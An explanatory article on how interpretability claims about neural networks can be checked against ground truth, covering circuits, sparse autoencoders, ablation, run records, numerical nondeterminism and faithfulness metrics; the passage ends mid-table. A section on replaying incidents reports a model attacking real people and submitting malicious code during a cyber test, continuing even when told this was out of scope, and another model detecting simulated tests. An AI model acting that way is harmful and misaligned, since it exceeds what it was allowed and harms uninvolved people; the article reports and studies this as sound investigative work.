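# Ground truth for interpretability claims about neural networks

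## What an interpretability claim says and what it can be checked against

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and an automatic training procedure, not a programmer, sets its millions or billions of constants. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, look at the values a network computes between input and output, change some of them, and propose explanations of what its parts do. They might claim that a direction in the network's internal state stands for a concept, or that a few dozen components carry out a task.

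Testing such a claim requires something to compare it with, usually called ground truth. This is an answer known independently of the method being tested, so researchers can use it to score the method's output. Ground truth is easy to get for many machine-learning tasks but scarce for claims about the inside of a network, and researchers disagree about what can take its place.

### One sentence on its way through a transformer

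Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece. One much-studied prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which most readers would complete with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this pattern to study GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model from OpenAI. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

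The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Mary" and "John" are one token each. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the layer computes

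h′ = h + Attention(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, to move information between positions. At the final token "to", a head compares a query vector computed there with a key vector from each token up to that point. The comparisons produce weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors from these positions and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the stream at "to". A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can therefore carry information about that name to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

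The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step processes each position separately. It expands the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function and writes a combination of the results back to the stream. The entries in the longer list are called neurons.

After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the stream at "to" into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Wang and colleagues summarised the model's preference by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 (e^3.56) in favour of the right name.

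### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes between a given input and its output. The value of one neuron at "store" is an activation, and so is the whole residual stream at "to" after the sixth layer. Researchers can record every activation, but it is difficult to say what any of them means. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

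One hypothesis about why neurons behave like this is superposition, which motivates *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Under superposition, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by assigning each property a direction that runs across many neurons. Researchers have therefore largely moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that researchers take the network to represent, usually as a direction in its activations. In the example sentence, "this name has already appeared" would be a candidate feature.

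Researchers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace of a representation and leaves what that subspace means as an open empirical question. Under the stricter definition, calling a direction a feature makes a claim that needs to be tested by experiment.

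A common tool for finding candidate features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector x, the SAE produces

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

where each dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary and zⱼ is the strength with which it is active on this input. Standard training minimises the average, over many activations, of

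‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes most of the strengths to zero, and the constant λ sets how much weight the penalty has relative to the reconstruction error. Counting the nonzero strengths would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. The dictionary directions usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every zⱼ and lengthening every dⱼ to match.

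*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. The SAE returns only directions and strengths. People or other language models then add labels such as "repeated name", typically by reading the texts on which a direction is most active. Neither term of the training objective includes these labels or anything about what later layers do with x.

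A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John pattern.

### Interventions

An intervention changes an activation during a run so that researchers can observe what follows. The most common kind is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by putting something else in place of its activation. Take one attention head at the final "to" of the example sentence:

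- Zero ablation sets the head's output to a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output at that position over many sentences of the same form with other names.
- Resampling ablation substitutes the output that the head produces on one other sentence, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to".

The choice matters because each version removes different information. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and Wang and colleagues noted that later parts may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset; zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean and resampling ablation remove what varies across the reference sentences and keep what is constant, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). An experiment can therefore remove the names while leaving general grammar intact, but its result depends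 partly on the reference sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because an average over ordinary sentences of the pattern would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a similar example, in which swapping activations between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden reveals the components that distinguish the two but misses any component that represents only "political leader".

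Mean and resampling ablation can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resampling inserts activations that actually occur on some input and then averages their effects. In a nonlinear network, these two calculations generally don't give the same answer.

### Present, used, or part of an algorithm

Suppose a researcher says that GPT-2 small "keeps track of which name is repeated" in the example sentence. This could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the activations contain this information, that the model uses it to choose "Mary", or that the model follows a particular procedure in which finding the repeated name is a step.

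A probe is enough to check a claim that information is present. Researchers train this simple classifier on activations, here the residual stream at "to" over many sentences, to predict whether the first or the second name is the repeated one. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is there, but not that anything downstream depends on it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommend using them only to generate hypotheses.

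Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. If removing the probe's direction lowers the logit difference, that supports the claim of use, though almost any damage to the stream might also lower it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had settled on a certain wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models drew on the hint again when they explained their answers. In the most favourable case, a direction in the activations predicted the hint with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a comparable random direction. But a direction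 fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the hint named. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use is "not established", which leaves open that the models use the hint by some other route.

A claim about an algorithm is stronger still, because it specifies particular steps. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that would solve the task: find all the names, strike out any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. A rival rule, "output the first name", also yields "Mary". Reversing the names at the start of the sentence distinguishes the two, because the procedure still yields "Mary" while the rival rule yields "John". Wang and colleagues tried a harder variant, in which an extra sentence mentions Mary again so that both names occur twice. GPT-2 small then assigned a higher probability to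 the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

This is good evidence that repetition matters to the model's choice, but it only covers inputs and outputs, and two networks with the same input-output behaviour can compute it in very different ways. To support the claim that the network carries out these steps, a researcher has to test the intermediate result. One way is to keep the text the same but replace the activation that supposedly holds "John is the repeated name" with its value from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name. If the proposed procedure is right, the output should switch to "John". Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

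Joshi and colleagues make similar distinctions for refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. Predicting refusal from a layer's activations justifies saying that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes refusal, that justifies a claim about the intervention under the tested conditions, but not a claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. Published work often fails to keep these claims separate. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would connect the two. Another three did so in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole field, but the sample includes some of its best-known work.

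### Why an explanation has no answer key

To score an image classifier, people label a set of photographs and measure the share of labels the classifier matches. Whether the label "fish" is correct doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. An explanation of how the network recognised the fish has no comparable label to be checked against, because nobody recorded the method the network learned. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that standard training optimises for prediction. Nothing in that training ties the prediction to a set of variables that an explanation could name.

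The labels of the original task cannot show whether an explanation of a model is correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label from the features that influence the model's prediction. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A correct explanation of such a model points to the fingers rather than the fins, even though fingers do not make something a fish.

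Researchers can still compare an explanation with several things, and each comparison has a gap.

| Compared with | A test on the example sentence | What agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Does the proposed procedure give the model's answers on new sentences? | Different procedures can give the same answers |
| Its recorded intermediate states | Do the stored attention weights show a head at "to" reading from "Mary"? | A value can be present without affecting the output |
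| Its responses to interventions | Does ablating that head lower the logit difference as predicted? | The result depends on the replacement value, and other heads may compensate |
| A mechanism known by construction | Does the method recover the steps of a network that someone built to follow a known rule? | The method may fail on a network that nobody designed |
| Success at a task | Can someone use the explanation to write sentences that mislead the model? | The same success may be possible without it |

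How much a comparison proves depends on the claim. If the claim is only that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by a certain amount, the measured drop is the ground truth. If the claim is about an algorithm, only a mechanism known by construction can serve as ground truth, and that mechanism usually belongs to a different network from the one people want to understand. Success at a task is weak evidence for an explanation unless it is compared with the success of a fair alternative method. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to find misleading sentences, but conceded that someone could have found them without it, given enough effort.

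Five views of what the standard should be follow from these options:

- A circuit is right if it reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it.
- Each step of an explanation must match a step in the network, so that changing an intermediate value has the same consequence in both.
- Methods must prove themselves on networks whose mechanism is known before anyone trusts them on networks whose mechanism is not.
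- An explanation is an estimate that records may not settle, because they may fail to single out one candidate (the problem of identifiability).
- The test of an explanation is its use, such as whether it helps people predict, repair or control a model better than they could without it.

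## What a record of a model's run must contain

Whichever of these standards researchers adopt, they need data to compare an explanation with. The data come from a record of the model's run, which contains its inputs, outputs and intermediate states, and the details someone else would need to run it again. The record shows what the network computed on a given input, though not what an activation means, so researchers who disagree about an explanation can at least check it against the same numbers.

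### Checking a claim against recorded runs

Suppose a researcher has looked at 50 runs of GPT-2 small on sentences like the Mary-and-John one and suspects that a certain attention head, at the final "to", reads from the name that occurs only once. The researcher first states this as a measurable claim, such as "in at least 95% of such sentences, the head puts more weight on the name that occurs once than on the name that occurs twice". The researcher then takes recorded runs that played no part in forming the claim, with other names, places and objects, and predicts which name will get more weight in each. Finally, the researcher compares these predictions with the stored attention weights and reports how many were right and where they failed.

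The runs have to be new because a network has so many activations to choose from. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher tested every head for some property at the usual 5% significance level, about seven would pass by chance even if no head had the property. A head chosen this way will look convincing on the 50 runs used to select it, and only new runs can show that the result was due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the point by treating every explanation as an estimate from a finite set of records.

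### Untouched runs and interventions

Many claims are about what would happen if some activation were different. A record of runs in which nobody intervened on the network can't settle them, however many runs it contains.

A very small network shows why. Let its output be

y = w₁a + w₂b,

where a and b are two activations that both respond to the repeated name, so that a = b in every recorded run. If the stored outputs also show that y = a every time, all that follows is that w₁ + w₂ = 1. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, setting a to zero wipes out the output. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, it changes nothing, and with both at one half it halves the output. The stored values are identical in all three cases, and a million more runs won't help as long as a and b move together. A single run in which a researcher changes a and leaves b alone gives the answer.

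Here one could read w₁ off the weights. Nobody can do that by eye for a network with billions of weights, but anyone who has them can rerun the network with a different value of *a*. If the weights are kept, people can add interventions to a record later, including ones that its makers never thought of.

### What to store

An adequate record contains the following items.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
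|---|---|
| Exact weights and their version | The provider updates or compresses the model, and the explanation no longer fits the network in use |
| Token ids, including the system prompt and chat template | The same visible text splits into different tokens, or unseen instructions go missing |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Researchers attribute to the network a word that came from the random draw |
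| Full output probabilities | A large shift in preference goes unnoticed because the top word stays the same |
| Activations, named by layer and position | Two researchers compare different quantities under one name |
| Tool results | A web page or file has changed, and the rerun takes another course |
| Replacement values used in interventions | Nobody can repeat the ablation, or tell what information it removed |
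| Numerical precision | Rounding differences look like real effects |
| Software and hardware | The same weights give slightly different activations for no visible reason |

A model's name is not enough to identify its weights or how a provider runs them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Some of these services were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version on a coarse measure of tool use. A checksum of the weight files would detect substituted weights, but not a fault in the software that runs them.

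The record should also store the input as token ids, so that readers don't have to guess what the model processed. The input can include a system prompt, which is text that an operator places before the user's message, and markers that a chat template adds to separate one speaker from the next. Users usually see neither, but every layer processes both. The visible text can also be ambiguous. GPT-2, for example, has different tokens for "Mary" with and without a space in front.

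Sampling, the step that chooses one token using the model's probabilities, can go wrong even when the network works properly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Someone with only the text might have looked for the cause in the network. If the record had also included the probabilities, the mismatch between them and the chosen tokens would have pointed to the sampler.

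The probabilities also show effects that don't change the chosen token. If an ablation cut GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the Mary-and-John sentences from 3.56 to 0.5, the odds for the right name would fall from 35 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, but a model that always outputs its most likely token would still produce "Mary".

The record should name each activation precisely because "the residual stream at layer 6" could mean the vector before that layer, after its attention step or after its MLP step, and some software counts layers from zero. For interventions, the record should include the replacement vector and its source, such as the sentence that supplied a resampled value or the set of sentences used to compute an average.

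### Storing activations or recomputing them

Consider a model with 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096, 32 attention heads per layer and numbers that take two bytes each. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has this shape. Storing its residual stream once per layer takes

32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes,

or about 262 kB per token. A run of 1,000 tokens needs 262 MB, and a million such runs need 262 TB.

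Attention patterns take more storage than the residual stream. In each head, every token has a weight for itself and for each earlier token, which makes about 500,000 weights per head in a 1,000-token run. With 32 layers of 32 heads and two bytes per weight, that adds about 1 GB per run. Storage for attention patterns grows with the square of the run's length, so a run of 10,000 tokens would need about 100 GB for them and only 2.6 GB for the residual stream.

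Full output probabilities also take a lot of storage. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the probabilities take another 256 kB per token, nearly as much as the residual stream in all layers together. A researcher who has the weights can instead store the vector that leaves the last layer, at about 8 kB per token, and calculate the probabilities from it when needed.

The alternative is to store only what is needed to run the model again. At four bytes per token id, a 1,000-token run takes 4 kB and a million runs take 4 GB, plus about 16 GB for a single copy of the weights. The token ids take up roughly 65,000 times less space than the residual streams. Recomputing is also faster than the original run. A model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but a replay can process all the tokens together because they are already known.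 According to Karvonen and colleagues, throughput is often three to five times higher. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers, reports a gain of up to 100 times when checking those computers' work.

Investigations of real incidents can involve hundreds of millions of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of relevant runs, so Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. If each of the 481 million transcripts were only 1,000 tokens long and came from the example model, the token ids would fit in 2 TB, while the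 residual streams would need about 126,000 TB.

A sensible compromise is to keep the tokens and settings for every run, and the activations for a small selection of runs. For the other runs, this relies on recomputed activations matching the originals, and they often don't match exactly.

### Why a second run can differ from the first

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Each addition rounds the result, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ should equal 0.1, but a computer working from left to right in floating point gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of eight numbers whose sum took 102 different values when a program repeatedly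 shuffled and added them.

When a language model computes its output from an input, the graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once but normally doesn't add up their results in whichever order they finish. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU also gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects, for this computation, the common explanation that the order of addition varies between two runs on the same machine because the GPU adds results as they finish.

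The rounding varies with the batch size, which is the number of requests a server handles together. When a batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum across several cores and combines the partial results. The numbers are then grouped differently, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no user can see or control.

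Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and there should be no randomness, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued the account of Feynman's birth with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the team replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

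The fix slows generation. In a test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. But the approach guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter a model's answers significantly. Models that write out long reasoning are especially prone to this, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

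To replay a run, a researcher should feed the stored tokens back into the model instead of having it generate the answer again. Both runs then have the same text at every position, so a near-tie between two tokens can't change what follows. Small differences in the activations remain, partly because processing all the tokens together can group the additions differently than processing them one at a time. The researcher can estimate the size of these differences by replaying a few runs at different batch sizes without any intervention. If an ablation changes the logit difference by less than these replays do, its effect can't be distinguished from numerical noise.

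### Verifying a run from fingerprints

The best measurements of how closely recomputed activations match the originals come from a related problem, in which customers want to verify that a company ran the model they paid for and not a cheaper version. Checking this means rerunning the model and deciding whether a discrepancy is harmless rounding or a different computation. Someone replaying a record needs to make the same distinction.

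*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a compact fingerprint of a run. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations and encodes their sizes and locations as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each encoding takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kB for the full last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B over the same tokens. The verifier reruns the model on the same text, finds the largest values again and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences.

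The method uses only large values because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues compared the activations at the 2,048th generated token across 2,000 runs of Llama 3.1 8B. The exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size) was the same in both computations for 99.5% of the 128 largest entries and about 91.5% of all 4,096 entries. The worst mismatches came mostly from the smaller half of the entries, where two numbers nearly cancel and rounding determines whether the result is zero. Most of these errors are tiny in absolute terms, so they should matter little for a claim about a strongly active direction, but they matter more for a claim about how often some activation is exactly zero.

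Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models with different GPUs, ways of dividing the work between GPUs and attention software. This harmless variation never exceeded the limits they had set, and the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision that they tried. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed limit was not sensitive enough for subtler changes, such as storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization), but they could detect 4-bit quantization by training a classifier on TOPLOC's fingerprints.

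Karvonen and colleagues propose two methods of their own. The one that works from text alone uses the random seed. Many systems sample a token by giving each candidate i the score

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

and choosing the highest, where ℓᵢ is the candidate's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise generated from the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly, so any disagreement has to come from the logits. The method records how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's winning score and averages this over many tokens. When both sides followed the same specification, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Compressing only the model's stored keys and values to 8 bits was harder to spot and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

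The other method compares activations. The provider and verifier each multiply the same activation vector by the same random matrix, which shrinks it to a few numbers while roughly preserving distances. They then measure how far apart the results are. This method detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens, because activations can differ even when the chosen token is the same.

Karvonen and colleagues treated several honest setups as equivalent, including two software packages for running models: vLLM, which is common in commercial services, and Hugging Face's library, which is common in research. For one of their three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching to the Hugging Face version produced discrepancies about as large as those from compressing the stored keys and values to 8 bits, so they left those runs out of their main comparison. A researcher who studies a model in one package and makes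 claims about its behaviour in another may therefore be studying a measurably different computation from the one the claims describe, even though the weights are identical.

Activation fingerprints prove that the model would compute these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider could write anything, run it through the right model and hand over correct fingerprints. If an interpretability claim is about why a model produced certain words, the record must also include the seed and the output probabilities, which are needed to show that the model produced them.

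### Which inputs to record

Even a complete and exactly reproducible record supports claims only about inputs like those it contains. For instance, if every recorded sentence repeats the second name, the record cannot show whether an activation tracks the repeated name or the second name, however many sentences it includes. Adding a few sentences that repeat the first name instead would distinguish the two.

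Records from one sentence pattern can distinguish rival explanations for that pattern without showing what the model does on other text. If an attention head reads from the unrepeated name in 10,000 sentences built from templates, a researcher can claim that it does so on those templates. To claim that the head moves names in general, the researcher would need records of ordinary text, where the same head might be inactive or do something unrelated. Descriptions of single neurons can likewise change with the dataset used to produce them.

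The fingerprint studies have similar limits. Karvonen and colleagues used 2,000 prompts from a collection of chat conversations and generated at most 512 tokens for each. Ong and colleagues used the same collection and found that rounding errors grew moderately with the length of the text. These results are reassuring about replaying a short chat, but less so about replaying the run of an AI agent that works on a task for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

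A record can also miss rare exceptions to a claim. If n independent runs contain no exception, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 1,000 runs, that is about 1 in 333. This bound holds only if the recorded runs are a fair sample of the situations the claim is supposed to cover.

### Replaying a recorded incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The model had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In its written reasoning, it called the people it was targeting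 "personas", which suggests that it may have attacked because it had concluded that they were part of the simulation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident. Long agent runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from that. They produced such a summary from the recorded run at the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited it to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet, then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions, using details from the original record.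 They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. It usually stopped only when the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. If a lack of information about the maintainer had caused the attack, supplying that information should have prevented it.

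The replay intervenes on the text the model reads, not on its activations, so it supports a causal claim about information and behaviour without identifying anything inside the network. It is also not an exact repetition, because the model worked from a summary instead of the original tokens, and the tool results were simulated and had to be believable. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on other models but excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the outcome. Storing every tool result would not have removed the need to simulate, because a model that takes a new course makes tool calls whose results nobody has recorded.

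### Tools, closed models and privacy

For models with public weights, free software does most of the recording. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, gives each activation in a model a standard name, returns the ones a researcher asks for and lets the researcher overwrite them during a run. The record should also include the library's default settings. By default, it puts a beginning-of-text marker before each prompt, and its original loading function rewrites the weights in a way that changes some intermediate vectors but leaves the output probabilities essentially unchanged. Another library, nnsight, offers similar access to models written in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. It also connects to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service that hosts large open-weight models. Researchers can send an experiment to NDIF and download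 only the values they need, so they don't need to own the hardware or store every activation. None of these tools automatically saves everything in the list above, so researchers still have to write down versions, settings and the origin of replacement values.

Outsiders studying a closed model typically receive its text and sometimes the probabilities of a few leading tokens, but not its weights or activations. They can't rerun the model independently, since the company may change or withdraw it. Unless the company grants special access, claims about the model's internals rest on records that only the company can make. AISI had some of this access. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of every model they analysed and ran the models with their filters for cyber-related content switched off.

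Records of real use may also contain personal or confidential information. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could study the unredacted transcripts of the incident, while a larger group could see redacted versions. AISI also shared transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Redaction protects people but makes the record less accurate as a reference, because replacing a name with a placeholder changes the tokens and therefore the activations at that position and potentially at every later one. Sharing the activations without the text can still expose private information, because they are computed from the text and can reveal much of what it says.

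## The view that a circuit is right if it reproduces the model's behaviour

Of the five standards, this one needs the least outside information. If a circuit's output still matches the full model's when researchers ablate everything else, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, at least with the replacement values they used. Researchers don't need to know beforehand how the network works, because they compare the circuit's output with the network's own, which anyone with the weights can compute for any input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats this match as the reason for studying a circuit, because a circuit that behaves unlike the model could lead to false conclusions about the model.

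On this view, a circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. GPT-2 small rarely ranked the wrong name above the right one in the original Mary-and-John sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a run in which it got only 79.7% of prompts of this kind right. A circuit that answered all of those prompts correctly would describe GPT-2 small less accurately than one that failed on the same prompts as the model.

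### How to measure faithfulness

Researchers first choose a behaviour and a set of prompts that elicit it, then decide how finely to divide the network. Most studies use attention heads and MLPs as the parts and call the connections between them edges. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier parts, so an edge is one term in the sum that a later part receives. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

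Ablating an edge changes what one part receives from another and leaves the other recipients alone. Let z_u be the output of part u in the current run and z′_u its output on a second, paired prompt. Let i_uv be 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Part v then receives

Σ_u [ i_uv z_u + (1 − i_uv) z′_u ].

The test has four steps:

1. Pair each prompt xᵢ with a prompt xᵢ′ that lacks the behaviour. For the Mary-and-John sentence, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
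2. Run the full model on xᵢ′ and store the output of every part.
3. Run the model on xᵢ, but use the stored values for every edge outside the circuit. Call the resulting output probabilities C(xᵢ, xᵢ′).
4. Compare them with M(xᵢ), the full model's probabilities on xᵢ.

One way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

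D(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)).

The sum runs over all tokens t. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a minus sign turns it into a score where higher is better:

F(C) = −(1/n) Σᵢ D(M(xᵢ) ‖ C(xᵢ, xᵢ′)).

Suppose "Mary" and "John" were the only tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A circuit that gives 0.8 and 0.2 scores −0.04, and one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores −0.37. A circuit that gives 0.99 and 0.01 scores −0.14, because the formula penalises it for being better at the task than the model.

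The other common comparison uses the average logit difference m between the right and wrong answers:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's, and 0 means it equals the empty circuit's. This score is easier to interpret but ignores all tokens except the two answers. It also compares averages, so a circuit can overshoot the model's logit difference on some prompts, fall short on others and still score 1. With KL divergence, errors on different prompts can't cancel out, because the divergence is never negative.

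### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour and still be incomplete if the network has a spare mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that contains two identical routes to the answer and succeeds if either one works. A circuit consisting of one route is perfectly faithful but omits the other.

They therefore add a criterion of completeness. Take any subset K of the circuit and remove it from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform alike, so

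|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every K, where F now stands for the average logit difference. In the example, let K be the one route in the circuit. Removing it leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model still succeeds by the other route. The gap is large, which exposes the omission.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that removing v in addition to K makes a real difference:

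|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

The set K is necessary because a circuit with both routes is redundant, so removing a part of one route changes nothing unless the other has already been removed.

Nobody can check completeness exhaustively for a large circuit, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. But requiring completeness still reduces the number of candidate circuits. Hanna and colleagues expect many different circuits to reach a given level of faithfulness, but few to be both faithful and complete.

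### The indirect object circuit

The founding case for this approach is Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary-and-John task, called indirect object identification (IOI). They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen target. With the final logits as the target, they found three heads that clearly favoured the right name. At the final "to", these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on that name. To check that the heads copy what they read, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of various names through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that determine where these three read from, and for the heads that feed those. The resulting circuit has seven classes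 of heads.

| Class | Active at | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Do the same by way of "went" |
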